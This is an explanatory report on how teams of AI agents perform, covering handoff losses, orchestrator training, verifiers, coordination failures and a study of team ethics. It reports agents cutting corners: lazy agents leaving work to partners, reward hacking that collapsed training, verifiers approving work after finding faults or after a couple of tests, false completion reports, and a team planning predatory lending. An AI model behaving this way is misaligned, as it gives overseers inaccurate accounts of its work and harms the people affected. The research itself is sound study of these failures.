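The team always won when a short message was enough, though the strongest model gained least. The team lost with every model when the next agent needed many exact details. On the travel plans, the same kind of handoff helped the two weaker models and badly hurt the strongest. This would make sense if the strongest model had little trouble with a full context, since a handoff would help it little and could still lose something important. However, the researchers used their own judgment to decide how much each message had to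 convey, and the three models differ in more than strength.

Giving the single agent the team's plan usually made it do worse. For example, Qwen3.5-27B's score on ALFWorld fell from 90.3% to 70.9%. The plan alone therefore doesn't explain the team's gains, which supports Anchan and Sen's focus on the context.

The loss from handoffs can also build up along a chain. In Liu's games, the usual handoff was a note of at most 300 characters, which each agent wrote from the previous note and the one life it had just played. On the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most marks, it averaged 1.65 with these notes. When the writer could also read the full record of all earlier lives, the average rose to 3.47, even though the notes did not get longer. Most of the loss therefore came from summarising summaries. Over all 56 games the effect was smaller, and access to the record recovered 0.39 of the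 0.64 marks lost.

Asking agents to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open didn't fix this, and the score stayed at 1.57. Allowing notes of 1,500 characters raised it to 3.83, perhaps because the longer notes had room for observations that no agent could explain yet. A rule that takes several lives to work out can't appear in the first note, and if the observations behind it are missing too, later agents have to start again.

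The ledger notes also formed a chain, with 19 handoffs on the longest ledgers, but the split system did no worse there than a fixed handoff penalty predicted. Copying a balance is much easier than working out a hidden rule, and the agents knew in advance what to write down. Liu also found that once a note stated a fact correctly, the next note did too in almost 90% of cases. For work that involves more discovery, Liu recommends storing the full record outside the agent's context and writing every summary from that record. A harness that already logs each action could do this with little extra work.

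### A million handoffs without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme division of a task so far. Its system, MAKER, gave each agent exactly one move in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. It solved the puzzle, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly, with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even at the time.

Each agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of all the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER runs several agents on the same move until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes on the winning position. It also discards any answer that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since a rambling answer is often a sign that the model is confused.

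At this length, even a tiny handoff tax is ruinous. However good the individual moves are, the chance of finishing without an error can't exceed

e^(−*h*(*L* − 1))

With the ledger example's *h* of 0.02, that chance is practically zero. With an *h* of one in a million, it is 35%, and an even chance requires an *h* of about 0.00000066. No ordinary summary is that reliable, but MAKER doesn't need to summarize, because the position of 20 disks on three pegs and the last move are all the next agent needs, and they fit in a couple of lines. When a handoff loses nothing, the formula for the best turn length gives the shortest possible turn, a single step per agent.

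Voting deals with the other source of error. Suppose that an agent gives the right answer with probability *p*, and that all the wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer is the first to get *d* votes ahead is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*)

If the agents are right 99.9% of the time, a single vote per move would give them no realistic chance of finishing. Requiring a move to win by two votes would give them about a 35% chance, and requiring three would give them about 99.9%. These estimates assume that the agents make mistakes independently, which was nearly true. In two separate runs over 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong both times. But one move in the full puzzle needed 18 votes, because several agents misread the same position in the same way.

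Voting is another reason to keep each agent's turn short. Two votes on a turn count as the same only if every move in them matches, which becomes less likely with each extra move. At 99% accuracy per move, doing a task in turns of 100 moves would cost about 2.7 times as much as doing it one move at a time.

MAKER's success depended on the researchers knowing how to divide the task before it began. They decided what counted as a step and wrote the strategy into every prompt: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve it, and repeat. No agent had to plan, decide what mattered or judge whether the work was finished. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve the same puzzle, but they chose it to test whether models can carry out clear instructions for a very long time.

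Meyerson and colleagues also tested whether agents could work out for themselves how to split up a task, using the multiplication of two long numbers. Some agents proposed ways to break up each problem, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. However, multiplication has a well-known method and one correct answer. The researchers leave open whether some important tasks can't be split this way, or would take too much computing to split.

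A file review falls between the ledger and the puzzle. The list of files provides the steps in advance, but no short record is known to contain everything the next agent needs, as the disk positions do in the puzzle. Whoever designs the handoff has to guess what will matter later, and the handoff tax depends on how good that guess is.

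## Do agents in a team cut corners too?

Agents in a team also cut corners, in every role. A worker can leave its share to a partner, an orchestrator can fail to delegate, and a verifier can approve work after a couple of tests. Giving each worker a single file doesn't rule this out, since some models certified a faulty proof even when it was the only one they had to check. The best experimental evidence is about workers trained together, whose corner-cutting was partly caused by a detail of the training formula.

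### A worker that leaves the work to its partner

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied teams of two agents that solve maths problems in conversation. A planning agent breaks the problem down and comments on progress, and a reasoning agent is supposed to do the calculations. Both run the same model with different instructions. An existing method, ReMA, trains them together and rewards them based only on whether the team's final answer is right.

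In one problem, the agents had to find how many ways the letters of ELLIPSE can be arranged. The planner noticed the two Ls but missed the second E, and calculated 2,520 by itself. The reasoning agent sent back an empty reply. When the planner said they had finished, the reasoning agent gave 2,520 as the final answer. The correct answer is 1,260, and an agent that had counted the letters for itself could have caught the mistake.

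Zhang and colleagues call this a lazy agent. To measure how much each agent contributed, they blocked the model's attention to one message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents' messages had a substantial effect. During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, and the team's score on 500 maths problems dropped from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of three problems. Adding an instruction never to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

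The researchers trace the problem to the loss, the formula that determines how each attempt changes the model. ReMA divides each attempt's effect by its number of turns, to stop long conversations from dominating the update. Leaving out some technical terms, the weight on each turn is

weight = *A* / *T*

where *A* is how far the attempt's reward exceeds the average for all the team's attempts at the same problem, and *T* is the number of turns. Suppose that two attempts start the same way and both reach the right answer, with *A* = 1. In one, the reasoning agent replies with a blank and the conversation ends after two turns, so each turn gets a weight of 0.5. In the other, it does the calculation and the conversation takes six turns, so each gets 0.17. The blank reply receives three times as much encouragement for the same result.

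For wrong answers, *A* is negative, so the same division discourages short attempts more than long ones. Zhang and colleagues claim that short wrong attempts are also penalized less, but that doesn't follow from their formula. The bias should therefore encourage blank replies mainly on problems that the planner can solve alone.

This explanation predicts that conversations with a lazy agent will be shorter than the others, and in the first 20 training steps they consistently were. Removing the division from the formula reduced the laziness but didn't end it, so the formula can't be the only cause. Still, these findings are evidence that training can teach an agent to do less, and no one has produced evidence this direct for single agents working through long lists.

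### Rewarding contributions and restarts

Besides removing the division, Zhang and colleagues added two rewards. The first rewards an agent for its causal influence, meaning how much its message affects what comes next. They measure this by removing the message from the history and checking how much the probability of the actual next message changes. A single measurement may depend on the exact wording, so they group messages that express the same idea across many attempts and average the results. A blank or copied message has little influence, so it gets little reward. A wrong message can also have a large influence, but the reward for the final answer counts ten times as much.

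More active agents have longer conversations, in which an early mistake can cause errors in later turns. The second reward therefore encourages useful restarts. The reasoning agent can output a marker to discard its earlier replies and start again from the planner's instructions. The researchers compare the probability the model assigns to its final answer with and without the discarded replies. The restart earns +1 if discarding the replies made a right answer more likely or a wrong answer less likely, and −1 if it did the opposite.

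The table shows average scores on seven maths tests for three sizes of Qwen2.5 model:

| Model size (parameters) | One agent, trained alone | Team trained with ReMA | Team trained with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

At every model size, the team with the lazy agent did worse than a single agent, and the repaired team did better than both. But some of the seven tests are very small. On one competition, the repaired team using the 14-billion-parameter model beat the single agent by ten points, which was three questions out of 30. The repaired teams also had longer conversations, so part of their gain may come from extra computation.

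When the researchers rewarded each turn separately, using scores from another model, training collapsed within 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking.

A subagent in a file review is less able to rely on a partner, because no other agent has its file. But when a team trains on one shared reward, it is hard to tell which agents earned it. Suppose 80 subagents review one file each and a grader inspects one file at random. A subagent that skims its file puts the team's reward at risk in only about one run in 80, so even a small penalty per step would favor skimming.

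### Orchestrators that work alone

The Chinese company Moonshot AI avoids this problem by training only the orchestrator. Its model Kimi K2.5, released in early 2026, can choose when to create subagents, up to about 100. In training, the subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains that a right or wrong final answer doesn't show which subagents did their jobs. Keeping the subagents fixed avoids having to divide credit among them, but it also means that this stage of training can't make them more thorough.

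The orchestrator has its own way of falling short. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement describes "serial collapse", in which an orchestrator does all the work itself although it could delegate, as a common failure. The feedback on delegation is slow and noisy, so a model that starts out working alone may never discover that splitting the task would help. To counter this, the training reward has three parts:

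reward = *λ*₁ × *r*(parallel) + *λ*₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Alone, this would encourage another trick, which the technical report calls spurious parallelism: starting many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The second part therefore rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. The third rewards the quality of the final result. Moonshot gradually lowers *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero, so by the end of training the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

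If a subtask counts as complete whenever a subagent says it is, the second part is the same for a thorough subagent as for one that skims. Only the reward for the result could then penalise skimming, and only if the grader noticed it.

Moonshot also limits the number of "critical steps" in a run. At each stage, this count includes the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest subagent, but not the steps that other subagents take at the same time. Suppose that each of 80 files takes five steps to review:

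| How the orchestrator divides the files | Critical steps |
|---|---|
| It reviews all 80 itself | 400 |
| 16 subagents review five files each | 1 + 25 = 26 |
| One subagent reviews 50 files and 15 others review two each | 1 + 250 = 251 |

The limit favours dividing the work evenly, and adding subagents with nothing useful to do doesn't lower the count. But the count would fall to 16 if the orchestrator skipped some files and assigned only 48 of the 80, three to each subagent. Again, only the reward for the final result discourages this.

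As training went on, the orchestrator used more subagents at once and its accuracy rose. On WideSearch, the test of collecting facts about many things, the team scored 79.0% and a single Kimi K2.5 agent scored 72.7%. On Moonshot's own collection of very large tasks, some involving more than 100 documents, the team scored 58.3% and the single agent scored 41.6%. Moonshot designed those tasks to reward working in parallel.

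On BrowseComp, the test of finding one obscure fact, the team scored 78.4% and the single agent 60.6%. But a single agent that discarded its history when its context filled up scored 74.9%, so starting with a fresh context closed most of the gap without any delegation. None of these comparisons includes an untrained orchestrator, so they don't show how much the special rewards helped.

There is little else to compare the method with. The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* found no other company in its sample that discloses how it trains an orchestrator. It also considers the published details too incomplete to reproduce Moonshot's results.

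Running more subagents at once doesn't necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests models as orchestrators and records both how many subagents run at once and how much time this saves. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Waiting and repeated work can cancel out the time gained by running more subagents.

### Missing items and false reports

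An orchestrator that does delegate may still list too few items or accept a subagent's false report. Nobody seems to have measured how often either happens. An incomplete list can easily go unnoticed, as when Claude Fable 5 checked for missing experiments against the same incomplete script that had launched them.

A false report is hard for an orchestrator to spot. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for teams of agents, found that failed runs often finish without any clear error signal. It also found that other models disagreed about the causes of failure, even when given the teams' final responses and the correct answers. An orchestrator has even less information, because it doesn't have the correct answers.

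### Verifiers that stop after two tests

The usual answer to false reports is a verifier, which may itself cut corners. Anthropic calls this the "early victory problem": the verifier runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares success. The company considers it the most significant way in which verification subagents fail, and suggests four remedies:

- Give concrete criteria, such as "Run the full test suite and report all failures", instead of asking the verifier to make sure that the code works.
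- Require tests of several scenarios and edge cases.
- Have the verifier try inputs that should fail, and confirm that they do.
- State explicitly that it must run every test before approving the work.

Anthropic makes the last point twice in its sample prompt, once with "MUST" in capitals. If the verifier rejects the work, the surrounding program sends the problems back to the agent that wrote the code, for up to three attempts. Anthropic gives no figures for how often verifiers stop early or how much the remedies help. It says that stronger orchestrators, such as Claude Opus 4.5, can increasingly judge a subagent's work without a separate verifier.

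A verifier can also find a problem and still approve the work. In March 2026 Anthropic described a system in which one agent builds an application and another grades it. Without careful prompting, Claude was a poor grader because it identified real faults and then talked itself into approving the work. Getting useful grades took several rounds of adjustment and a fixed minimum score for each criterion.

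In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that verifiers often made superficial checks even when their prompts asked for thorough ones. Adding a check of the result against the task's overall goal brought a gain of 15.6%.

The same study provides the best-known breakdown of why teams fail. Six expert annotators helped to analyse more than 200 tasks run on seven team frameworks, and the resulting taxonomy is called MAST. Three of its categories concern stopping early or checking badly:

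| Type of failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| The team stops before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| Nobody checks the result, or the check is incomplete | 8.2% |
| A check takes place but reaches the wrong verdict | 9.1% |

Together these make up 23.5% of the failures that the researchers labelled, not 23.5% of runs. Agents stopped too late more often than too early. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which gives the same MAST percentages, attributes a further 12.4% to agents not recognising that the task was complete. Communication breakdowns between agents made up another 32.3%.

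These shares come from old models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama), and they differ between versions of the MAST paper. But the types of failure have persisted. In October 2026, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* listed agents that submit their work while still waiting for information they had requested, and agents that never recheck a result. It matched these to MAST's categories for premature termination and missing verification.

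### Does a fresh context make a better checker?

Anthropic's other reason for using a separate verifier is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested this by having models rate code and short stories. The models rated their own earlier output higher than identical output that the researchers credited to another model.

Much of the models' preference for their own text seems to come from labels showing who wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for text labelled as its own, GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for text labelled as another model's, and most models did both. Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own text once the researchers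 excluded two judges that were poor at telling good text from bad.

A verifier that starts afresh and isn't told who did the work should therefore be fairly free of this bias, even if it runs the same model. It also doesn't see the reasoning behind the work, which might have persuaded it that a mistake was justified.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether such a verifier catches more errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces of work, including Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them in four ways:

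| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, sees only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, also sees the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh reviewer found no more of the planted errors than a single self-check did. Its combined score was slightly higher because it raised fewer other complaints, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Song found that the fresh reviewer had a reliable advantage only over a second review in the same session. The fresh reviewer caught more of the critical errors (40% compared with 32%) but fewer of the major and minor ones.

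The comparison is fragile. The fresh reviewer led by 37.2% to 25.7% in the first run but trailed by 25.0% to 28.6% in the second. Song excluded the third self-check run because most of its findings also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so the model might not have produced them. With that run included, the fresh reviewer's lead would have been statistically significant.

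Both kinds of reviewer were bad at noticing omissions, the errors most like unfinished work. The fresh reviewer found 19% of the places where Song had removed required functionality, and the self-check found 20%. The fresh reviewer found just 13% when it also had the original request, even though a reviewer that sees only the work may have no way of knowing what is missing.

Nobody appears to have compared fresh-context checks with self-checks at scale. Song's experiment used one model and 150 planted errors in short pieces of work, and it didn't test whether a verifier can tell that an agent skipped 69 of 80 files.

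A different model might catch errors that the original model misses. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song had GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models review the same 30 pieces. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7%. Claude's two reviews would have found about 47% if they had missed errors independently, so they shared some blind spots, the same problem that limits voting.

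However, the mixed pair may have done better simply because it had a better reviewer. It didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

### What a plain program can take over

The orchestrator's role is the easiest to replace with a program. A program that loops over a complete list can't take on all the work itself, skip 32 of the files or end the run early. When there is no such list, as in an open-ended web search, a model still has to decide how to divide the task.

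The program can also do the mechanical part of a verifier's job. Anthropic's sample code tells an agent, in capitals, to run the whole test suite, then extracts a pass or fail from its reply. A program that ran the tests directly would get the result without relying on the agent. The program could also use the harness's log to see which files each worker opened and how many lines of each it read, then send the unread parts to another worker. *Maat* (2026) proposes similar checks at handoffs, such as rejecting a report that lacks a required field.

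*Think Locally, Explain Globally* estimates that moving control of the task, the stopping decision and verification into ordinary code eliminates the types of failure that make up over two thirds of the MAST total. That seems too optimistic for a file review, because those types include agents disobeying the task's instructions and verifiers reaching the wrong verdict, which a program can't always detect. *Maat* more cautiously describes its match with MAST as conceptual, not as proof that its checks solve the problems.

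A narrower estimate includes only the failures that a loop with a fixed list controls directly, which are stopping too early and failing to recognise the end of the task. These make up 18.6% of the MAST failures. Adding every case of missing or incomplete verification would raise the share to 26.8%, though a program can do only some of those checks.

The worker's job still needs a model whenever it requires judgment. A program can confirm that every line of a file reached the worker's context, but not that the worker examined the lines carefully. Checking for care takes another reviewer, and in Song's experiment a single review missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors.

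## What happens when the parts of a task depend on one another?

When the parts of a task have to fit together, the whole can fail even if each agent does its own part thoroughly, because no agent knows what the others assumed. Teams help most when the parts are independent, and they can do much worse than a single agent when each step builds on the one before. Newer models have reduced some of these losses, but even the best model can't adapt to a change it can't know about.

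### Two agents and one interface

Suppose one agent writes a function that looks up records, and another writes the code that uses it. The function returns a list, but the second agent's code expects a dictionary, in which every entry has a label. Both agents work carefully, and both pieces of code pass their own tests. Git, the standard tool for combining code changes, finds no conflict because the agents changed different lines. The finished program then breaks the first time it looks up a record.

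Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, use this example to illustrate one kind of task in a set of 155 for pairs of coding agents. In 70 of the tasks, the agents need to agree on an interface like this one. In the other 85, both have to change the same code in ways that clash, although a solution that satisfies both requests exists. The researchers gave both requests to one agent running Claude Opus 4.8, or gave one request each to two agents that worked at the same time without knowing about each other:

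| Type of task | One agent with both requests | Two agents with one request each |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interface | 86% | 57% |
| Clashing changes | 62% | 16% |

The agents in a pair generally passed the tests for their own requests, so careless work on the parts explains little of the gap. Telling them that they had a peer did not help significantly. Letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss and used more tokens. Their messages were mostly about the right things, but the agents often read them too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

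These pairs had no orchestrator, because the researchers wanted to imitate programmers who make requests independently. An orchestrator that knows both requests can settle the interface before the work starts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) tested something similar in a small experiment with Muku's own scheduling software. One agent renamed an invoice field and changed its unit from dollars to cents, while another wrote code that added up invoices. With no warning, or only a vague one that a teammate might be editing the file, Opus 4.8 failed all 15 times. When the software described the exact change in advance, the model succeeded all 15 times. The software also controlled the order of the merges, which may explain some of the improvement, but the second agent could not have known the new field without the description.

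An agent that only reads files rarely has this problem, but the user with 80 files also asked for fixes. If one subagent changes a function in file 12 that file 60 calls, the subagent responsible for file 60 needs information about the change.

### Separate parts and sequential steps

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the broadest comparison of tasks that do and don't divide well. They ran up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six tests, using a single agent and four designs of team:

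- Independent: three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralized: an orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds and combines their results.
- Decentralized: three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the subagents, which can also exchange some messages directly.

All the designs had the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The table shows how far the worst and best team designs raised or lowered the single agent's score on five of the tests:

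| Test | One agent's score | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −39.1% |

These changes are relative, so the 80.8% gain on Finance Agent means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the 70% loss on PlanCraft means it fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. On the sixth test, which used command-line tasks, the independent team gained 1.7% and the centralized team lost 19.2%. Across all six tests and all four designs, the average effect of using a team was almost zero (−0.3%).

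A question about a merger is easy to divide among agents. One can look into regulation and news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations, while the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent with the same budget searched one source at a time and covered less.

PlanCraft is different because each move changes which moves are possible next. In one example, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, putting six blocks on the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralized team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Only the third agent was needed, because looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages.

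That result reflects poor division of labour as much as a limit on teams. The experiment applied every design to every task. An orchestrator that could choose not to delegate might have made the wall itself. The 70% loss came from the independent team, whose agents never communicated. The three designs with communication lost between 39% and 50%.

The tasks were also short. The single agent needed about seven turns on average, so its context had little chance to degrade. The experiment therefore measures the overhead of coordination well, but it provides little evidence about the benefit of fresh contexts and can't show whether one agent or a team would do better on a dependent task that fills a long context.

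### Predicting which design will win

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a system's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and several measures of coordination. On held-out data, it explains about 37% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.373). A simpler formula with only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents reaches an R² of 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little.

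An earlier version of *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), based on four tests, reported a better fit, with an R² of 0.513. It also reported that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. According to the later version, this number is an estimate based on the tokens in the agents' records. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from 53% with one agent to 63% with an independent team.

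The formula is better at ranking the designs than at predicting their scores. It chose the best of the five in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for guessing, but those cases came from the same tests that the researchers used to fit it. They also tried it on three newer models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3, on BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid team would score 56% and be the best design for all three, but the hybrid scored between 39% and 44% and was never the best.

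The paper's main practical rule is that extra agents bring diminishing returns once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues call this their most robust result, but the statistical support is weaker than that suggests. The term that tests whether extra agents help less on tasks where a single agent does well was not significant under their stricter check (*p* = 0.105). The term that remained significant shows only that systems score higher on those tasks. The rule also has exceptions. On Finance Agent, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% working alone and 79% in a centralized team.

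Whether the parts of a task are separate seems to be a better guide than its complexity to whether a team will help. Finance Agent and PlanCraft have almost the same score on the paper's scale of task complexity (0.407 and 0.419), but teams did far better than a single agent on Finance Agent and far worse on PlanCraft.

### Swarms that build a game

For an August 2026 report, Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. The parts of this task depended on one another, unlike those of the report's search for security flaws, where an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil another agent's work.

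An agent proposes each change as a pull request, which someone then has to merge into the main version. Anthropic tracked the share of requests that the swarm merged, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. The models differed widely:

- Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but left most changes unmerged. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 requests and closed few of them. Many requests conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The merged share fell steeply as the swarms grew.
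- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files.
- Sonnet 5 merged a high share while its agents also worked on one another's files.

Assigning roles to the agents, or making one of them the chief executive, made little difference.

All the games were bad. They ran at unplayable speeds, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. A high merge rate shows that agents didn't block one another, but not that they made parts that work well together. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games, so a single agent might have done no better, but Anthropic did not report a comparison. Keeping to one's own files also makes sense when the parts can be made separate, but becomes a weakness when two files need to change together.

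### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model tend to make the same choices, including what to name their working copies of the code and what to build. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to build impressive things, over half chose either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws images by simulating light. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, which they could have warned one another about.

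A choice that is harmless for one agent can also do damage when every copy makes it. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. They set up programs that requested access 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Similarity could help agents that have to match without communicating. Suppose that each copy chooses a list with probability *p* and a dictionary otherwise. If they choose independently, the chance that two copies match is

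*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The copies match 50% of the time when *p* is 0.5 and 82% of the time when *p* is 0.9. But if a program has ten such interfaces, the copies match on all ten only 14% of the time, even when *p* is 0.9. Similarity also doesn't help in the invoice example, where the second agent's code would have been right if the field had not changed.

### Facts that only one agent has

The parts of a decision can depend on one another, as the parts of a program do. Anthropic tested this in much the same way as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. All four agents had facts that pointed to the wrong option, but each had only some of the facts that showed the right one.

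In 400 rounds per model, groups running most of the models chose correctly between 17% and 36% of the time. Groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and one agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A correct choice required a majority, which four agents voting at random would reach in 31% of rounds, so most models did about as well as chance, or worse. Anthropic compares this to human groups, whose discussions converge on what everyone already knows, while members don't mention what only they know or don't press it once a consensus forms.

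A team can also fail to use what one of its members knows. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, a study from Stanford, Emory and Apple, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents rank 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving a disaster at sea. One agent on each team received the experts' reasoning about each item. After four rounds of discussion, the team's ranking had 55.6% more error than that agent's own ranking. Telling the team which agent was the expert did not help, as its ranking then had 58.6% more error than the expert's.

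The teams tended to compromise. In a version of the ranking task set on the moon, the expert explained that the astronauts' suits already controlled their temperature and refused to rank a portable heater any higher. Another agent praised the arguments on both sides and suggested moving the heater up to eighth place. On two of the three tasks, teams that compromised more did significantly worse, and larger teams did worse on all three. But compromising also limited the harm when one member tried to sabotage the ranking.

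The ranking tasks used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are small and now old. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams that included more recent models on five sets of 100 exam-style questions. They reported that the teams fell between 6.3% and 41.1% short of an ideal that always picks a member with the right answer, if there is one. Compared with the best single model, the teams were within two percentage points on four of the five sets and 10.5 points behind on the fifth, mathematics. When the researchers told the teams which member was strongest on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four sets, though a real team would seldom have that information.

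The evidence that teams perform worse than their best member is strong for older models ranking survival items, but much weaker for newer models answering questions. In a file review, the "expert" would be the only subagent that had read a particular file. If the orchestrator averaged that subagent's warning with the views of agents that hadn't read the file, it could lose the finding in the same way.

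### The constraint that nobody had

A requirement can also be missed because it applies to the whole task rather than to any one part. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, a study by Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They set 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. Ten required consulting proposals and two required software.

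On average, teams running Claude Opus 4.1 scored higher than a single agent on the business goal and lower on ethics. In one case, summarised by the news site Infobae, a bank wanted to raise its margins with new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it recognised this as predatory lending, and instead proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. It scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team planned a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

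Single agents refused requests more often, which raised their ethics scores, but about 78% of the gap between single agents and teams remained after the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. A manager agent split each task, and the agents tended to overlook anything it left out of the subtasks. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, did not. Some agents ignored emails that raised concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own.

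One software task was to recommend news articles that would get the most views, from a collection in which false stories were more popular. The single agent combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as filtering out headlines in capitals, in 30 of 50 runs, while the team relied on a model's predictions alone in 37 of 50.

The software tasks were built so that no solution could score best on both profit and ethics. This alone means that a team that explores more options and finds a more profitable one will often score worse on ethics. The explanation that constraints got lost comes from reading transcripts, and the researchers did not test it by writing the constraint into every subtask. It is still plausible, and it would apply to ordinary instructions too. If a user asks for a test run after every fix and the orchestrator leaves this out of the subagents' prompts,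 the subagents can't follow the instruction, however thorough they are.

### Which limits have shrunk?

Several of these problems are smaller in newer models. Sonnet 5 merged its changes where Sonnet 4.6 could not, and Mythos 5 pooled its facts far better than the other models. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between teams and single agents fell from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consulting tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the other software task, which was about treating sepsis. The gap didn't shrink on the news task, because single agents and teams became more cautious by the same amount. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of planning for simulated physical tasks, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable.

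Coordination between coding agents has improved less clearly. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks with overlapping features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. The agents sent vague or late messages, broke commitments and misjudged what their partners were doing. *Relic* (2026) repeated the comparison on 47 of these pairs of features with the newer Claude Opus 4.6. One agent completed 26 and an ordinary pair completed 13, again half as many. A pair using the paper's own system for organising agents completed 28. Much of the loss can evidently be removed, though in this case it took a better system for organising the agents rather than a better model.

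Dividing information among agents still puts them at a disadvantage. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares this to computer networks, where separate machines can hold conflicting versions of the same data and have to spend time communicating. Tran and Kiela's argument implies that even a group that pools its facts perfectly can't beat an equally capable single agent that has all of them and uses them well. To come close, each agent has to pass on whatever the others need, which brings back the overhead of handoffs.

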